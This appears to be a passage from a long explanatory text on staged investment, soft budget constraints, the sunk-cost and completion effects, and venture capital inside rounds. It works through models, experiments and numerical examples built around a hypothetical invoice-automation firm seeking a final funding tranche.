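Investors can also overfund when they are spending their own money and have no reputation to protect. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, model a founder who has no money and an investor who cannot tell at first whether the founder's project is good or poor. The founder knows. Events happen in this order:

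1. The investor offers terms and pays for the first stage.
2. The investor learns which kind of project it is. A good one finishes after this stage and pays out. A poor one needs a second stage, and the investor can raise its expected value by monitoring it closely.
3. The investor decides whether to pay for the second stage.

The founder of a poor project benefits from finishing it, for instance through experience and reputation. But if the investor stops it halfway, the founder ends up worse off than if they had never started.

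In an invented example, a project has up to two stages, each costing $10 million. A good project returns $16 million after the first stage. A poor project may sell for $20 million after the second. The chance of that sale is 75% if the investor spends $3 million on monitoring and 40% otherwise.

At the outset, a poor project loses $8 million on average, because it costs $23 million with monitoring and returns an average of $15 million. Once the investor has spent the first $10 million, finishing costs another $13 million and still returns $15 million on average. Finishing therefore gains $2 million on average, so a rational investor finishes the project.

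The founder can work this out in advance. A threat to stop the project is not credible, so founders with poor projects apply for funding too. If 70% of founders have good projects, the investor still makes an average profit of $1.8 million per founder, so the investor keeps lending. Without the poor projects, the average would be $4.2 million.

Economists call this expectation of rescue a *soft budget constraint*. János Kornai used the idea to describe socialist firms that ignored their losses because they knew the state would cover them. Many explanations of soft budgets are political, such as a government's fear of unemployment, but Dewatripont and Maskin show that the profit motive is enough to produce them.

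They also show that having less money can help an investor. Suppose the first investor has only $10 million and must find someone else to pay for the second stage. The newcomer cannot see how much monitoring the first investor has done. Even if it assumed the first investor had monitored as much as possible, it would need $13.3 million of a successful $20 million sale to recover its $10 million on average. The first investor then has much less reason to monitor.

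| A poor project's second stage | One investor pays for both stages | A second investor must pay |
|---|---|---|
| First investor's part of a $20 million sale | $20 million | $6.7 million |
| Average gain to that investor from monitoring | $7 million | $2.3 million |
| Is monitoring worth $3 million? | Yes | No |
| Average sale proceeds | $15 million | $8 million |
| Is the second stage worth $10 million? | Yes | No |

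Founders with poor projects can foresee that the second investor will refuse, so they do not apply. Dewatripont and Maskin stress that the investor's available cash matters, rather than the investor's size. A venture fund that keeps large reserves for its existing companies may therefore be more prone to rescues than a bigger fund that has already committed its money.

In this model, the investor who pays for the second stage correctly follows the forward-looking rule. The loss arises because founders know the investor will follow it. An investor who expects to fund many companies might therefore gain by refusing to fund a second stage that is worthwhile on its own. In the example, refusing costs $2 million, but if it convinced later founders that the investor would not rescue them, it would save an average of $2.4 million on each of them.

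This works only if founders know the quality of their projects when they apply. A founder who cannot tell how hard the last invoices will be has no reason to avoid applying, and the refusal would waste a project worth finishing.

### Making interim results look better

Staged funding also gives founders a reason to make their results look good at the next review. In *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, Cornelli and Yosha (2003) model a venture capitalist who pays for the first stage and keeps the right to abandon the project. Before the venture capitalist decides whether to continue the project, the entrepreneur can bias the short-term results upwards, which makes the venture capitalist less likely to abandon it.

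The invoice firm could do this without stating a false figure. If the next payment depended on cutting the manual share to 15%, the firm could turn away customers who send illegible scans, or have its engineers write quick fixes for the invoices in this month's sample. The manual share would fall, but the investors would learn little about how much it would cost to finish the project.

Cornelli and Yosha's remedy is convertible debt, a loan that the investor may exchange for shares. In a 1997 version of the paper, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt*, they found that an entrepreneur financed with an ordinary mixture of debt and shares will always manipulate the results. With convertible debt, better results still reduce the risk of closure, but they also make the investor more likely to take shares. This reduces the entrepreneur's profit, so the entrepreneur has a reason not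 to exaggerate. That reason is weaker for an entrepreneur who expects the company to close at the next review unless the results improve, since a smaller part of the profit is better than nothing.

*Manipulation and Fraud with Staged Financing* (2015) compares two rounds of short-term funding with a single long-term payment and finds that total manipulation can be higher or lower with staged funding. In that model, measures to prevent fraud work better when regulators target the first round. This suggests that the invoice firm's investors should agree on how to measure the manual share before they pay the first $5 million, rather than auditing it only before the last payment.

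### When good projects lose their funding

The same lack of information can end projects worth continuing. Dewatripont and Maskin extend their model by letting capable founders choose a slow but very profitable project. Suppose it needs both $10 million stages and returns $40 million. Halfway through, investors cannot distinguish it from a poor project.

If small investors assume that any project asking for more money is poor, they refuse to pay for a second stage. Capable founders then choose the quick project, which returns only $16 million, so only poor projects would need a second stage. This makes the assumption self-fulfilling, and it can persist even if nearly all founders are capable.

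Investors with enough money for both stages could earn more by paying for every project to the end. With 70% capable founders, this would earn 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 8 − 20 = $10.4 million on average, compared with $4.2 million from funding only quick projects. Monitoring is not worthwhile here because most of the projects do not need it. Funding only quick projects keeps poor founders away, but it also reduces returns, especially in fields where valuable work is slow. A firm that needs several years to automate its rare cases may look just like one that will never manage it.

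Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, find that funding stops too early for a different reason. An entrepreneur has an idea that may be good or worthless, and neither side knows which. In each period, events happen in this order:

1. The entrepreneur offers the investor a share of the eventual payoff.
2. The investor accepts and pays for the period, or refuses.
3. The entrepreneur spends the money on the project or diverts it to private benefit.
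4. If the idea is good and the money went into the project, it succeeds with probability λ and pays R. Otherwise nothing happens, and the game continues.

If α is the current probability that the idea is good, a period of honest work without success lowers it to

α(1 − λ) / (1 − λα)

Each period of work costs cλ and has an expected payoff of αλR, so it is worth funding as long as αλR is at least cλ. It is efficient to stop when α falls to c/R. But the entrepreneur could keep the cλ instead of spending it. To prevent this, the expected payoff must cover the investor's cost and give the entrepreneur at least as much as diverting the money would. Funding therefore ends, at the latest, when α falls to 2c/R, twice the efficient level.

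Suppose a project costs $1 million a quarter, has a 10% chance of success each quarter if the idea is good, and pays $50 million if it succeeds. Then c is $10 million. Continuing is efficient until the probability that the idea is good falls below 20%, but in the model funding stops once it falls below 40%. If the probability starts at 70%, it is efficient to fund up to 22 quarters without success, but investors in the model fund at most 12.

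Diverting money need not mean theft. Bergemann and Hege note that the model works equally well if the entrepreneur saves effort instead. A similar problem could arise at the invoice firm if its founders spent the final tranche on new products because they found that work more interesting than dealing with illegible scans.

The outcome also depends on whether the investor can see the entrepreneur divert money. An investor who can see a diversion but cannot prove it in court knows that the idea is still untested, and so remains willing to fund it. That makes diversion more tempting. As hopes for the project fade, the investor can keep the entrepreneur honest only by releasing money more and more slowly. An investor who cannot see the diversion assumes that the work failed and becomes more pessimistic, so the entrepreneur cannot prolong the project indefinitely. Bergemann and Hege surprisingly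 find that the project is worth more with the less informed investor. This result does not apply generally, because the investor in their model has no way to enforce proper use of the money, while a real investor who sees a problem may be able to replace the management.

Even a project that everyone believes in can fail if it does not get its next round of funding. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, call this financing risk. Investors who expect funding to be scarce later can protect a company by giving it more money at the start, but this reduces the value of being able to stop. Innovative companies suffer most, and investors turn to less innovative ones.

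The invoice firm's staged plan has this weakness. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the remaining $15 million will be unavailable even after a successful first stage, in which case the investors sell for $5 million. The chance of success needed to justify the plan then rises from about 19% to 24%. Staging is still far better than paying everything at once if success is uncertain. At a 50% chance of success, the risk of a shortage would have to exceed about 58% for paying at once to be better. At a 90% chance of success, a risk above about 6% makes paying at once better, and the investors should then set aside the whole $20 million at the start.

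## Experiments on spending, nearness to completion and the choice to continue

When investors keep funding a project, their reasons are rarely clear from the decision alone. They may have learned something from the earlier spending, or they may have had a reputation to protect. Experimenters can rule out many such reasons by describing the same prospects to two groups of people, changing only the amount already spent, and comparing what the groups choose.

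In most of these experiments, participants say what they would do at an imaginary company. In a smaller number, participants can win or lose real money, and the results often conflict with those of the other experiments.

*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014), a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies, separates two kinds of decision. In a *utilization decision*, people have paid for something in full and choose whether to use it, as with the football ticket in the blizzard. In a *progress decision*, they choose whether to pay more, which they must do before they get the benefit. Whether to pay a final tranche is a progress decision, so experiments with tickets are only indirect evidence about it.

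### Responsibility for the first choice

Barry Staw's 1976 experiment with business students became the model for much of this research. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) describes the usual procedure:

1. Participants play a chief executive and choose which of two projects, such as consumer products or industrial products, will receive a sum like $8 million.
2. They learn that the project they chose has done well or badly.
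3. They divide another sum, such as $10 million, between the two projects.

To test the effect of responsibility, experimenters let some participants make the first choice and tell the others that a predecessor made it. After bad news, people who made the choice themselves usually invest more in the failing project than the others do. The common explanation is *self-justification*, meaning that they invest more to avoid admitting that they chose badly.

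Another explanation is that people who choose a project liked it better to begin with, while those who inherit one might have preferred the alternative. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured these preferences in 2009 and found that they accounted for the whole effect of responsibility. Someone with good reasons for favouring consumer products may reasonably stay with them after one bad year.

Sleesman and colleagues' 2012 meta-analysis of the causes of escalation, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, found that preferences had a positive effect, but it was too small to explain the effect of responsibility. It also found no difference in escalation between studies in which participants actually made the first choice and studies in which the experimenters assigned it. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* points out that this is also a problem for the self-justification account, which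 implies that real responsibility should matter more than imagined responsibility.

Staw's task also differs from a request for a final tranche, because participants divide a fixed sum between two continuing businesses, neither of which is close to being finished. The task has no obviously correct answer either, since a struggling business may benefit most from more money.

### The plane that is 90% finished

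Arkes and Blumer wrote the scenario that most resembles a decision to fund a final stage. An airline company has put $10 million into developing a plane that radar cannot detect. When the project is 90% complete, another firm starts selling a plane that does the same thing and is much faster and far more economical. Arkes and Blumer asked whether the company should spend the last 10% of its research money on finishing its own plane.

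College students in Ohio and Oregon each answered one version. Some versions asked about starting the plane from nothing, and some described a company called Acme instead of asking the student to imagine being president.

| Role of the student | Work already done | Cost of going ahead | Students who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 90% | Last 10% of the funds | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| President | None | $1 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
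| President | None | $10 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Outsider judging Acme | 90% | $1 million | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Outsider judging Acme | None | $1 million | 2 of 37 (5%) |

The difference between 85% and 17% is very large. Arkes and Blumer added the $10 million version in case students had assumed that a plane developed for $1 million would be a poor one. That version addresses this concern, but starting the plane costs ten times as much as finishing it. The two groups therefore did not consider the same plane at the same remaining cost in either comparison.

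Students were more willing to continue when they answered as president than when they answered as outsiders, which suggests that personal involvement matters. But a similar comparison using two ski trips showed no such difference, and Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion.

Garland (1990) tested 407 students with five levels of past spending. Roth and colleagues report that willingness to put in more money rose linearly with the share of the budget already spent. People therefore seem to respond to spending throughout a project, not only near the end.

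### Optimism after the decision

People also tend to be more optimistic about a project when money has already been spent on it. Arkes and Blumer asked other students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41% among the 76 who read that the plane was 90% complete and 34% among the 82 who read that work had not begun.

These estimates could be a cause of the decision to continue or an excuse for it. Arkes and Hutzel (2000) tried to find out which in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect* by giving the plane scenario to 148 students. They told half of them that the marketing department, whose past estimates had been very accurate, put the chance of success at 34%.

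| Chance of success | Would pay, 90% complete | Would pay, not yet begun |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing forecast of 34% | 26 of 37 (70%) | 11 of 38 (29%) |
| No forecast | 24 of 37 (65%) | 7 of 36 (19%) |

Without a forecast, students estimated the chance of success at 38% for the nearly finished plane and 30% for the new one. The forecast almost removed this difference but had little effect on the difference in willingness to pay.

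In a second experiment, with 230 usable answers, some students estimated the chance of success before deciding whether to invest and others after. The estimates averaged 50% before the decision and 57% after. Arkes and Hutzel conclude that people mostly decide first and then raise their estimate to justify the decision. They therefore doubt that a more realistic forecast would do much to stop people from continuing.

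The invoice firm's investors need a chance of success above about 49% to justify paying the $20 million at once, so it matters whether they estimate that chance before or after deciding. A partner who would have said 45% before deciding might say 52% afterwards, and the calculation would then appear to support a decision the partner had already made.

Novelty may have a similar effect. Arkes and Hutzel describe a 1998 study in which Schmidt and Calantone asked business managers about developing a sensor for car airbags. The managers were more likely to continue with an innovative sensor than with a minor improvement, and thought it more likely to succeed, although the financial results were identical. Arkes and Hutzel treat this as a sunk-cost effect, but the study varied how new the product was, so it may instead show that people forgive bad results more easily in an exciting project.

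### Spending or nearness to the end

In the plane scenario, the project that has used 90% of its budget is also 90% finished. Students who want to complete it may be influenced by the money already spent or by the *completion effect*, a greater willingness to fund a project because it is nearly finished, regardless of how much has been spent on it.

A third possibility is that they are being sensible. If the rest of the work is cheap, finishing can be worthwhile even when starting from nothing would not be. The second experiment by Arkes and Hutzel shows how much this could matter. Its students read that the company had spent either 90% or 10% of its research money on the plane, and 63 of 109 in the first group would finish it, compared with 45 of 121 in the second. They also estimated the chance of success with and without the remaining money:

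| Research money already spent | Chance if funded | Chance if not funded | Gain from funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 68% | 51% | 17 points |
| 10% | 69% | 29% | 40 points |

The first group would get 17 points for the last tenth of its budget. The second would get 40 points for the remaining nine tenths of its budget, or about 4.4 points per tenth. By the students' own estimates, each dollar would add nearly four times as many points for the plane that was almost finished. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore be rational, though this does not make that plane a good investment, since a better one was already on sale.

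To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to describe projects in which spending and progress do not go together. Suppose that each of these invented projects needs another $20 million and would be worth the same once finished:

| Already spent | Work finished | People who respond to spending | People who respond to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | 30% | More willing to continue | Less willing |
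| $20 million | 90% | Less willing | More willing |

An investor who followed the forward-looking rule would treat both projects alike.

In 1993, Conlon and Garland separated the effects of spending and completion in a study of a research and development project. Information about completion, but not about spending, seemed to drive continued investment. *The critical point*, a paper on the psychology of ending projects, reports their argument that earlier research had confused spending with completion and may have exaggerated the importance of sunk costs.

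Garland and Conlon (1998), in *Too Close to Quit*, repeated and extended the work with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. They found "overwhelming support" for the importance of completion and no sign of the usual sunk-cost effect. They explain this by *goal substitution*. A company starts a project to make a profit, but as the project advances, finishing it gradually replaces profit as the goal. Boehne and Paese (2000) also tested the completion effect. Roth and colleagues count them among the researchers who argue that studies have often mistaken this effect for a response to sunk costs.

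In *The effects of sunk cost and project completion on information technology project escalation*, Keil, Truex and Mixon (1995) asked business students whether to continue funding an uncertain computing project. They varied how much the company had spent, how complete the project was and whether the company had an alternative. Students became more willing to continue as either spending or completion rose, and were more likely to mention the spending when they explained their choice. Having an alternative weakened their tendency to continue.

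In *Looking forward and looking back*, Moon (2001) proposed that spending and the need to finish put pressure on people at the same time, separately and in combination, and tested this with 340 participants. Completion is the better supported of the two effects because it appears in all of these studies, but the experiments do not rule out a separate response to spending.

### What the completion effect means for a final tranche

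An investor can disregard the money already spent and still overpay because the project sounds almost finished. The words "final tranche" give that impression by themselves. If goal substitution is the cause, it may also affect investors who joined late, since they can want to see a project finished without having paid for its earlier stages.

How close a project seems to completion depends partly on the goal its owners set. The invoice firm has automated 70% of its invoices. If the goal is 98%, it is 71% of the way there. If it lowers the goal to 85%, it is 82% of the way there, although its software has not improved. It could also call the project 80% complete because it has spent $80 million of a planned $100 million, which would bring past spending back into the decision as a measure of progress.

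Nearness to the end should carry no extra weight once the estimate of the cost to complete has taken it into account.

### Losses and waste

The economist Richard Thaler explained the sunk-cost effect with *prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, usually where they started. They feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, which is called *loss aversion*. They also become less sensitive to further gains or losses as the total grows, so losing the tenth million hurts less than losing the first.

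A simple value function with both features, where *x* is the change in millions of dollars, is

v(x) = √x for gains and v(x) = −2√|x| for losses

Suppose that a manager can pay $1 million for a 10% chance of receiving $9 million. This loses $100,000 on average. Someone who has lost nothing so far compares a value of 0 for refusing with

0.1 × √8 + 0.9 × (−2√1) ≈ −1.5

and refuses. A manager who has already lost $9 million, and still measures from the point before that loss, gives stopping a value of −2√9 = −6. The value of paying is

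0.1 × (−2√1) + 0.9 × (−2√10) ≈ −5.9

This manager pays because another million adds little to the pain of the loss, while success would almost erase it. The cause is declining sensitivity to further losses. The doubling of losses affects both options equally, so it does not change the choice. The manager must also still be counting the $9 million, since one who had accepted that loss and started again from zero would refuse.

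Arkes and Blumer add that people find a loss especially unpleasant when it is certain. Stopping a project makes the loss certain, while continuing leaves some hope, however slight, of avoiding it.

They think the underlying motive is a wish not to appear wasteful, and they tested this with a scenario about a printing company that has just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new press. A week later, a bankrupt competitor offers it a press for $10,000 that works 50% faster than its current press at about half the cost. When the company had bought trucks, 49 of 64 students said they would buy the competitor's press. When it had bought a press, only 43 of 81 did. The competitor's press offered the same proportional improvement over the current press in both versions, but in the second, buying it made the $200,000 press look like a waste. A further experiment that removed a remaining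 difference in speed gave the same result.

An automation company could make this mistake if a cheap outside model became better than the software it had spent years building. Switching to the model would make the earlier work look wasted, so the company might turn it down and pay its engineers to finish its own software.

The evidence that people act to avoid waste is mixed. Zhu and Feldman's 2025 replication, *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, gave 659 online participants three scenarios from a 1996 paper by Arkes. People avoided waste in the scenarios about a movie package and a tent project, but not in the one about a tax program. In the tent scenario, they often gave waste as a reason. The researchers' check that the tax scenario had worked as intended failed, so its result is weak evidence against the theory. The replication tested waste avoidance as a motive, and did not test whether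 people generally continue a project because of what they have spent.

### The pooled results

Roth and colleagues combined research from 1976 to 2013. Across 62 samples of progress decisions, past spending raised willingness to continue by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.62. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who read about past spending was more willing to continue than about 67% of those who did not. The average for utilization decisions was 0.58, which was not reliably different from the average for progress decisions.

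Researchers may not publish studies that find no effect. Roth and colleagues estimate that it would take about 75 unpublished samples with no effect to reduce the average effect for progress decisions to 0.2. Unpublished studies are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though fewer would be enough to lower the average that far if some had found the opposite effect.

The effects behind this average vary widely. Even after Roth and colleagues allowed for differences such as the participants' age and the type of study, the underlying effects had a standard deviation of about 0.8. If those effects follow a bell curve around 0.44, more than a quarter are negative, meaning that past spending made people less willing to continue.

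Economic training did not clearly protect people from the sunk cost effect. People familiar with economic decisions showed an effect 0.37 standard deviations smaller, but the confidence interval ran from 0.93 smaller to 0.20 larger, so the data are consistent with either substantial protection or none. Arkes and Blumer had found no benefit in a utilization decision, in which they asked students to choose between a $100 ski trip and a $50 trip they expected to enjoy more, with both already paid for. About a third chose the more expensive trip, whether or not they had studied economics, and even when an economics professor handed out the question in class after teaching them about sunk costs.

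The sunk-cost effect on decisions to use something already paid for faded with time since the payment, but the effect on decisions to continue a project was larger when a long time separated the first investment from the next. Roth and colleagues suggest that people treat the elapsed time as a further investment. A company that has worked on automation for five years could therefore face more pressure to continue than one that has spent the same amount in a single year.

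### Experiments with real money

In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022) turned the usual scenario into an investment task with real payoffs. They varied the size of the first investment and whether the participant was responsible for it. Participants then chose between ending the project and paying more to finish it.

When participants could lose money, they were less likely to continue if the first investment was larger, which is the reverse of the usual sunk-cost effect. The same participants showed the usual effect when they answered hypothetical questions. Even those who showed it strongly in their hypothetical answers showed the reverse when they could lose money. Responsibility made no difference, and people who particularly disliked waste did not react more strongly to past spending.

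This finding is a serious problem for the scenario studies, because it comes from comparing what people say they would do with what the same people do. The meta-analysis does not resolve the problem, since its search ended in 2013 and most of its studies used hypothetical scenarios. In that older research, though, the effect on progress decisions was larger in surveys and field studies than in scenario experiments, which does not fit a simple rule that the effect disappears outside hypothetical cases.

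The effect did not appear in some earlier games. Roth and colleagues describe a computer treasure hunt by Friedman and colleagues (2007), in which players paid to sail to islands and then paid to dig. Most players ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging.

Other experiments with real payoffs did find behaviour that looks like the sunk-cost effect. In Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021), *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, participants worked to earn a lottery and could then exchange it for a plainly better one. About 23% kept the worse lottery. The endowment effect, a tendency to value something more because one owns it, accounted for about a third of this. Because participants only chose between two lotteries, the result is stronger evidence that people value what they have worked for than that they will pay to finish a failing project.

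Experiments on responsibility have had equally mixed results. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) tested Staw's idea under the rules of experimental economics. They varied whether participants had made the first investment, whether the news about it was good or bad, and whether that news came with a gain or a loss. Participants reacted differently to bad news when it brought a financial loss and they were responsible for the investment. This finding is narrower than a general tendency to invest more after bad news.

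*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* found a clearer effect of responsibility in a card game based on poker. In the first of three experiments, 51 people each played 100 rounds against a computer. At each stage they could spend points to reveal another card or give up and keep their remaining points, which counted towards a cash bonus. In some rounds the computer had made the early bets. Participants were more likely to keep betting when they had made those bets themselves.

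They also became less likely to continue as the number of earlier bets rose. This resembles the reverse effect that Negrini and colleagues found, but there is another possible explanation. The five bets were 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 points, so each new bet was larger than all the earlier ones together. Someone who stopped late in the round may have been responding to the size of the next bet.

Later experiments in the series compared participants' choices with the option that had the higher expected value. People stayed too long when they were responsible for the original bet, when they liked it, or when the results were described as losses. Without these influences, they were more likely to quit when they should have continued. For the invoice firm, this suggests that investors who had no part in the original decision may be less likely to overfund the project but more likely to abandon it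 when it is worth finishing.

Early studies of utilization decisions, which concern how much people use something they have already paid for, found a small positive effect of sunk costs, and later studies found an even smaller one. Arkes and Blumer sold theatre season tickets at the full price of $15 or at a randomly assigned discount of $2 or $7. Those who paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets for the first five plays, compared with 3.3 in each discount group. The groups had only 17 to 19 people each, and the difference was no longer reliable for the last five plays.

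Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, ran a much larger test with 1,806 people, who bought tickets for an online task. Raising the price by $2 increased the time they spent on the task by only 1.1 minutes, or 0.09 standard deviations. The researchers also used 11,328 videos to vary how long YouTube viewers had to wait before skipping an advertisement. A longer wait had no significant overall effect on how much people engaged with the video, partly because more people left before the video started.

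### Why the results conflict

The plane scenario gives no sales forecast, scrap value or account of what will happen to the president's career, so students may imagine that the company could at least sell a few finished planes or learn something from building one. The rules of a game with real payoffs have to specify what each result is worth, so fewer imagined benefits can affect the choice. Hypothetical choices also cost participants no money, and people may care less about avoiding waste when doing so does cost them money.

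This could explain why the effect disappears, but not why it reverses. Negrini and colleagues suggest that participants may be averse to risk and judge the decision separately from the rest of their wealth, a habit economists call *narrow bracketing*. In a hypothetical example, two participants start with $20 each. One has spent $2 on a project and has $18 left, and the other has spent $10 and has $10 left. Each can pay another $5 for an even chance of receiving $13, an average gain of $1.50.

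Suppose both participants value money by its logarithm, a standard way to represent caution, and consider only the money in the experiment. The gamble would leave the first participant with either $13 or $26, worth as much to them as a certain $18.40. Stopping would leave them with $18, so they continue. The gamble would leave the second participant with either $5 or $18, worth as much to them as a certain $9.50, so they stop and keep their $10. The project offers both participants the same prospects, but the second participant's larger earlier payment has made them more cautious.

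Negrini and colleagues argue that loss aversion could also explain the reverse effect. They found that participants who were already facing a loss invested less, the opposite of what Thaler's explanation predicts. In the card game, by contrast, participants invested more when the results were described as losses. Prospect theory is consistent with either result, depending on the reference point people use and how quickly their sensitivity to losses declines, so neither finding shows whether the theory is right.

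People may also add the cost of starting a project to the cost of finishing it and give up too readily, as the fully informed participants in Baliga and Ely's experiment tended to do.

### Evidence about professional investors

The experiments do not justify assuming that a professional investor will continue because of a large sunk cost. Most participants were students, and Roth and colleagues found only three samples of progress decisions made by non-students familiar with economic decisions. They describe a study by Garland and colleagues (1990) in which people who knew the field in question showed no sunk-cost effect. They also describe one by Fennema and Perkins (2008) in which MBA students and accountants made better decisions than psychology students about continuing a property project.

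The completion effect has somewhat better support among professionals, because the participants in *Too Close to Quit* included experienced bank managers. But that study measured what people intended to invest. None of the real-money experiments described here varied how close a project was to completion while keeping past spending the same, so the completion effect has not been tested under the real-money conditions in which the sunk-cost effect reversed.

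Laboratory games also leave out pressures that a fund manager faces. Participants play for small sums, usually for less than an hour or two, and seldom have to defend a loss to colleagues or clients. A partner who chose a company five years ago and has reported its progress to clients ever since has stronger reasons for self-justification than someone who has just lost a few points in a card game. But a fund can compare the project with other investments, and having an alternative weakened escalation in the study by Keil and colleagues.

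Investors may therefore err in different directions, depending on their position. An investor who chose the company and believes the project is nearly finished is more likely to pay too much for the final tranche. But someone who inherited the investment, or who sees the $80 million mainly as a warning about losing more, may refuse a tranche that is worth paying.

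## What venture capital records show

Venture capital firms regularly decide whether to keep funding a project. They raise money from *limited partners*, such as pension funds, and invest it in young companies over several rounds, and they can stop before any round. Databases list who invested in each round and what became of the company, so researchers can check whether firms stop when a company's prospects worsen. But the databases leave out investors' forecasts at the time, which makes it hard to tell a bad decision from bad luck.

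### Stopping less often as prospects fall

In *Throwing good money after bad?*, Guler (2007) studied US venture investments between 1989 and 2004. Firms became less likely to end an investment as they took part in more rounds, even though expected returns were falling.

The test compares changes from round to round in how often companies succeed, usually by listing on the stock market or being bought, and how often investors quit. An investor who learns from each round should quit more often as success becomes less likely. Guler found that investors instead quit less often as success became less likely.

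In *IPOs, trade sales and liquidations*, Giot and Schwienbacher followed 6,000 US companies and found that the chance of a stock market listing also declines over time, after first rising and then leveling off.

The comparison leaves out the cost to complete. If the invoice firm needed only $5 million more instead of $20 million, the chance of success needed to justify paying would be 12% instead of 49%. An investor could therefore be right to continue as the chance of success falls, if the remaining cost falls fast enough. The remaining cost probably does not fall that fast in most start-ups. Parry (2025), in *Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation*, estimates that the average US start-up spends about $4 million a year in its early stage and $16 million a year in its late stage, so most of the cost is still ahead when the later rounds begin.

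Continuing may also have option value. *Venture Capitalists' Decision to Withdraw* (Chi, 2012) treats quitting as a real option and examines how the investor's other holdings change the effect of uncertainty on that decision. The value of waiting is limited, though, because a venture fund must sell its investments before it closes.

### Pressure to keep paying

Guler also interviewed investors and company managers for a dissertation, *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, and concluded that individual bias explained only part of the pattern. The structure of venture investing also gave people reasons to continue.

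Other investors are one source of pressure to keep funding a company. Venture firms usually invest together, in a group called a syndicate. Some contracts contain a "pay-to-play" clause, under which an investor who skips a funding round loses rights or a large part of its share. Investors are also informally expected to stand by their companies in hard times, as Devigne, Manigart and Wright explain in *Escalation of Commitment in Venture Capital Decision Making* (2016). Research summarised by HKUST (2017), a Hong Kong university, found that firms are less likely to choose a partner that has often withdrawn from syndicates. Firms with past ties to the abandoned investors are especially reluctant.

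An investor who continues for this reason is not honouring a sunk cost. The fund's clients may still be worse off, because the deals the firm protects may go to a later fund with different clients.

Partners also consider their own standing within the firm. A committee normally has to approve each new payment, which should correct for one partner's attachment to a company. Guler suggests that such safeguards can introduce office politics instead. For instance, a partner might approve a colleague's weak request, hoping for the same treatment later.

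The fund's deadline adds to the pressure, according to Guler's interviews. A plausible reason is that money left over late in a fund's life has too little time to pay off in a new company, so the partners put it into one they already back. But deadlines can also cut funding short. Parry cites evidence that start-ups funded late in a fund's life are less likely to get more money afterwards.

Some venture firms handle these pressures better than others. Guler found large differences in how well firms ended failing investments, but none in how well they managed successful ones. Firms with more experience and fewer spare resources were better at ending failing investments, and this ability predicted their long-run performance.

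### Inside rounds

In an *inside round*, only existing investors take part. *Inside Rounds and VC Returns* (Ewens, Rhodes-Kropf and Strebulaev, 2015) found that companies are more likely to fail after an inside round than after a round with new investors. They are also less likely to go public, and they return less cash per dollar invested. The relationship remained strong when the researchers considered escalation of commitment, mismeasured returns and a shortage of capital as explanations.

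Broughman and Fried (2012) collected detailed records of 45 Silicon Valley companies sold in 2003 or 2004 for *Do VCs Use Inside Rounds to Dilute Founders?* Of the 21 companies that had at least one inside round, 4 (19%) made a profit for their venture investors, compared with 12 (50%) of the 24 that had none.

These figures do not prove that the inside investors were wrong to pay. Outsiders may have refused because the company was already weak, and Broughman and Fried found good evidence of this. Almost all the founders said their existing investors had encouraged them to look for new investors first. Inside rounds also became more common as the stock market fell after 2000. In 58% of inside rounds the company's valuation was lower than in the previous round, compared with 25% of outside rounds. Broughman and Fried use the term "backstop financing" for inside rounds that fund a company when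 outsiders will not.

A weak company can still be worth funding. In the earlier calculation, the invoice firm's investors should pay for a first stage if the chance of success is above about 19%. If they funded many such companies, each with a 25% chance, about three quarters would fail, but every decision to fund them would still have been right. Failure rates can also mislead in comparisons between booming and quieter markets. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that start-ups first funded in booming markets are more likely to go bankrupt, but that those that go public are worth more at that point.

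Low returns are stronger evidence of a mistake than high failure rates, but they can also mislead, because new money may protect the value of shares investors already own. Suppose a company would fetch $5 million if it closed today and would be worth $18 million on average with another $10 million of funding. Its investors, who already own 80% of it, put in the $10 million and receive new shares that make up 25% of the company.

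| | Pay $10 million | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the new shares | $4.5 million | None |
| Value of the old shares | $10.8 million | $4 million |
| Cash kept | None | $10 million |
| Total | $15.3 million | $14 million |

The new shares are worth less than half of what they cost, but buying them leaves the investors $1.3 million better off. A study that measured only the return on the new shares would count the purchase as a bad investment.

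Some successful companies have also relied on existing investors. *On Getting An Outside Lead* (2014), a post on the AVC blog, gives YouTube as an example. The venture firm Sequoia led YouTube's first major round and, as far as the writer could tell, every later one until Google bought the company. Sequoia was putting more money into a company that was doing well, not rescuing one that no outsider would fund.

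### Whether insiders exploit founders

Investors might also use inside rounds to take a larger share of the company cheaply. With no outsider to set the price, investors who control the board can sell themselves new shares at a low valuation. In one case that Broughman and Fried describe, an inside round cut the founders' holding from 8% to 0.007%. The company later did very well on the stock market, the founders sued, and the investors settled for $15 million.

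If this were common, valuations in inside rounds would be low relative to the companies' eventual sale prices. Broughman and Fried found that, in companies' last rounds, valuations relative to sale price were roughly two and a half times as high for inside rounds as for outside ones. Three of the 21 founders who had been through an inside round thought its terms were unfair. In all three cases, the investors lost money and had first claim on the sale proceeds, so a fairer price would not have helped the founders.

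Insiders may pay too much because they fear lawsuits, because a high valuation makes their record look better when they raise their next fund, or because they are too optimistic. The price set in an inside round is therefore poor evidence of a company's value. If the invoice firm's existing investors valued it at $60 million in the next round while the only outside offer was $5 million, the $60 million would not be a market price.

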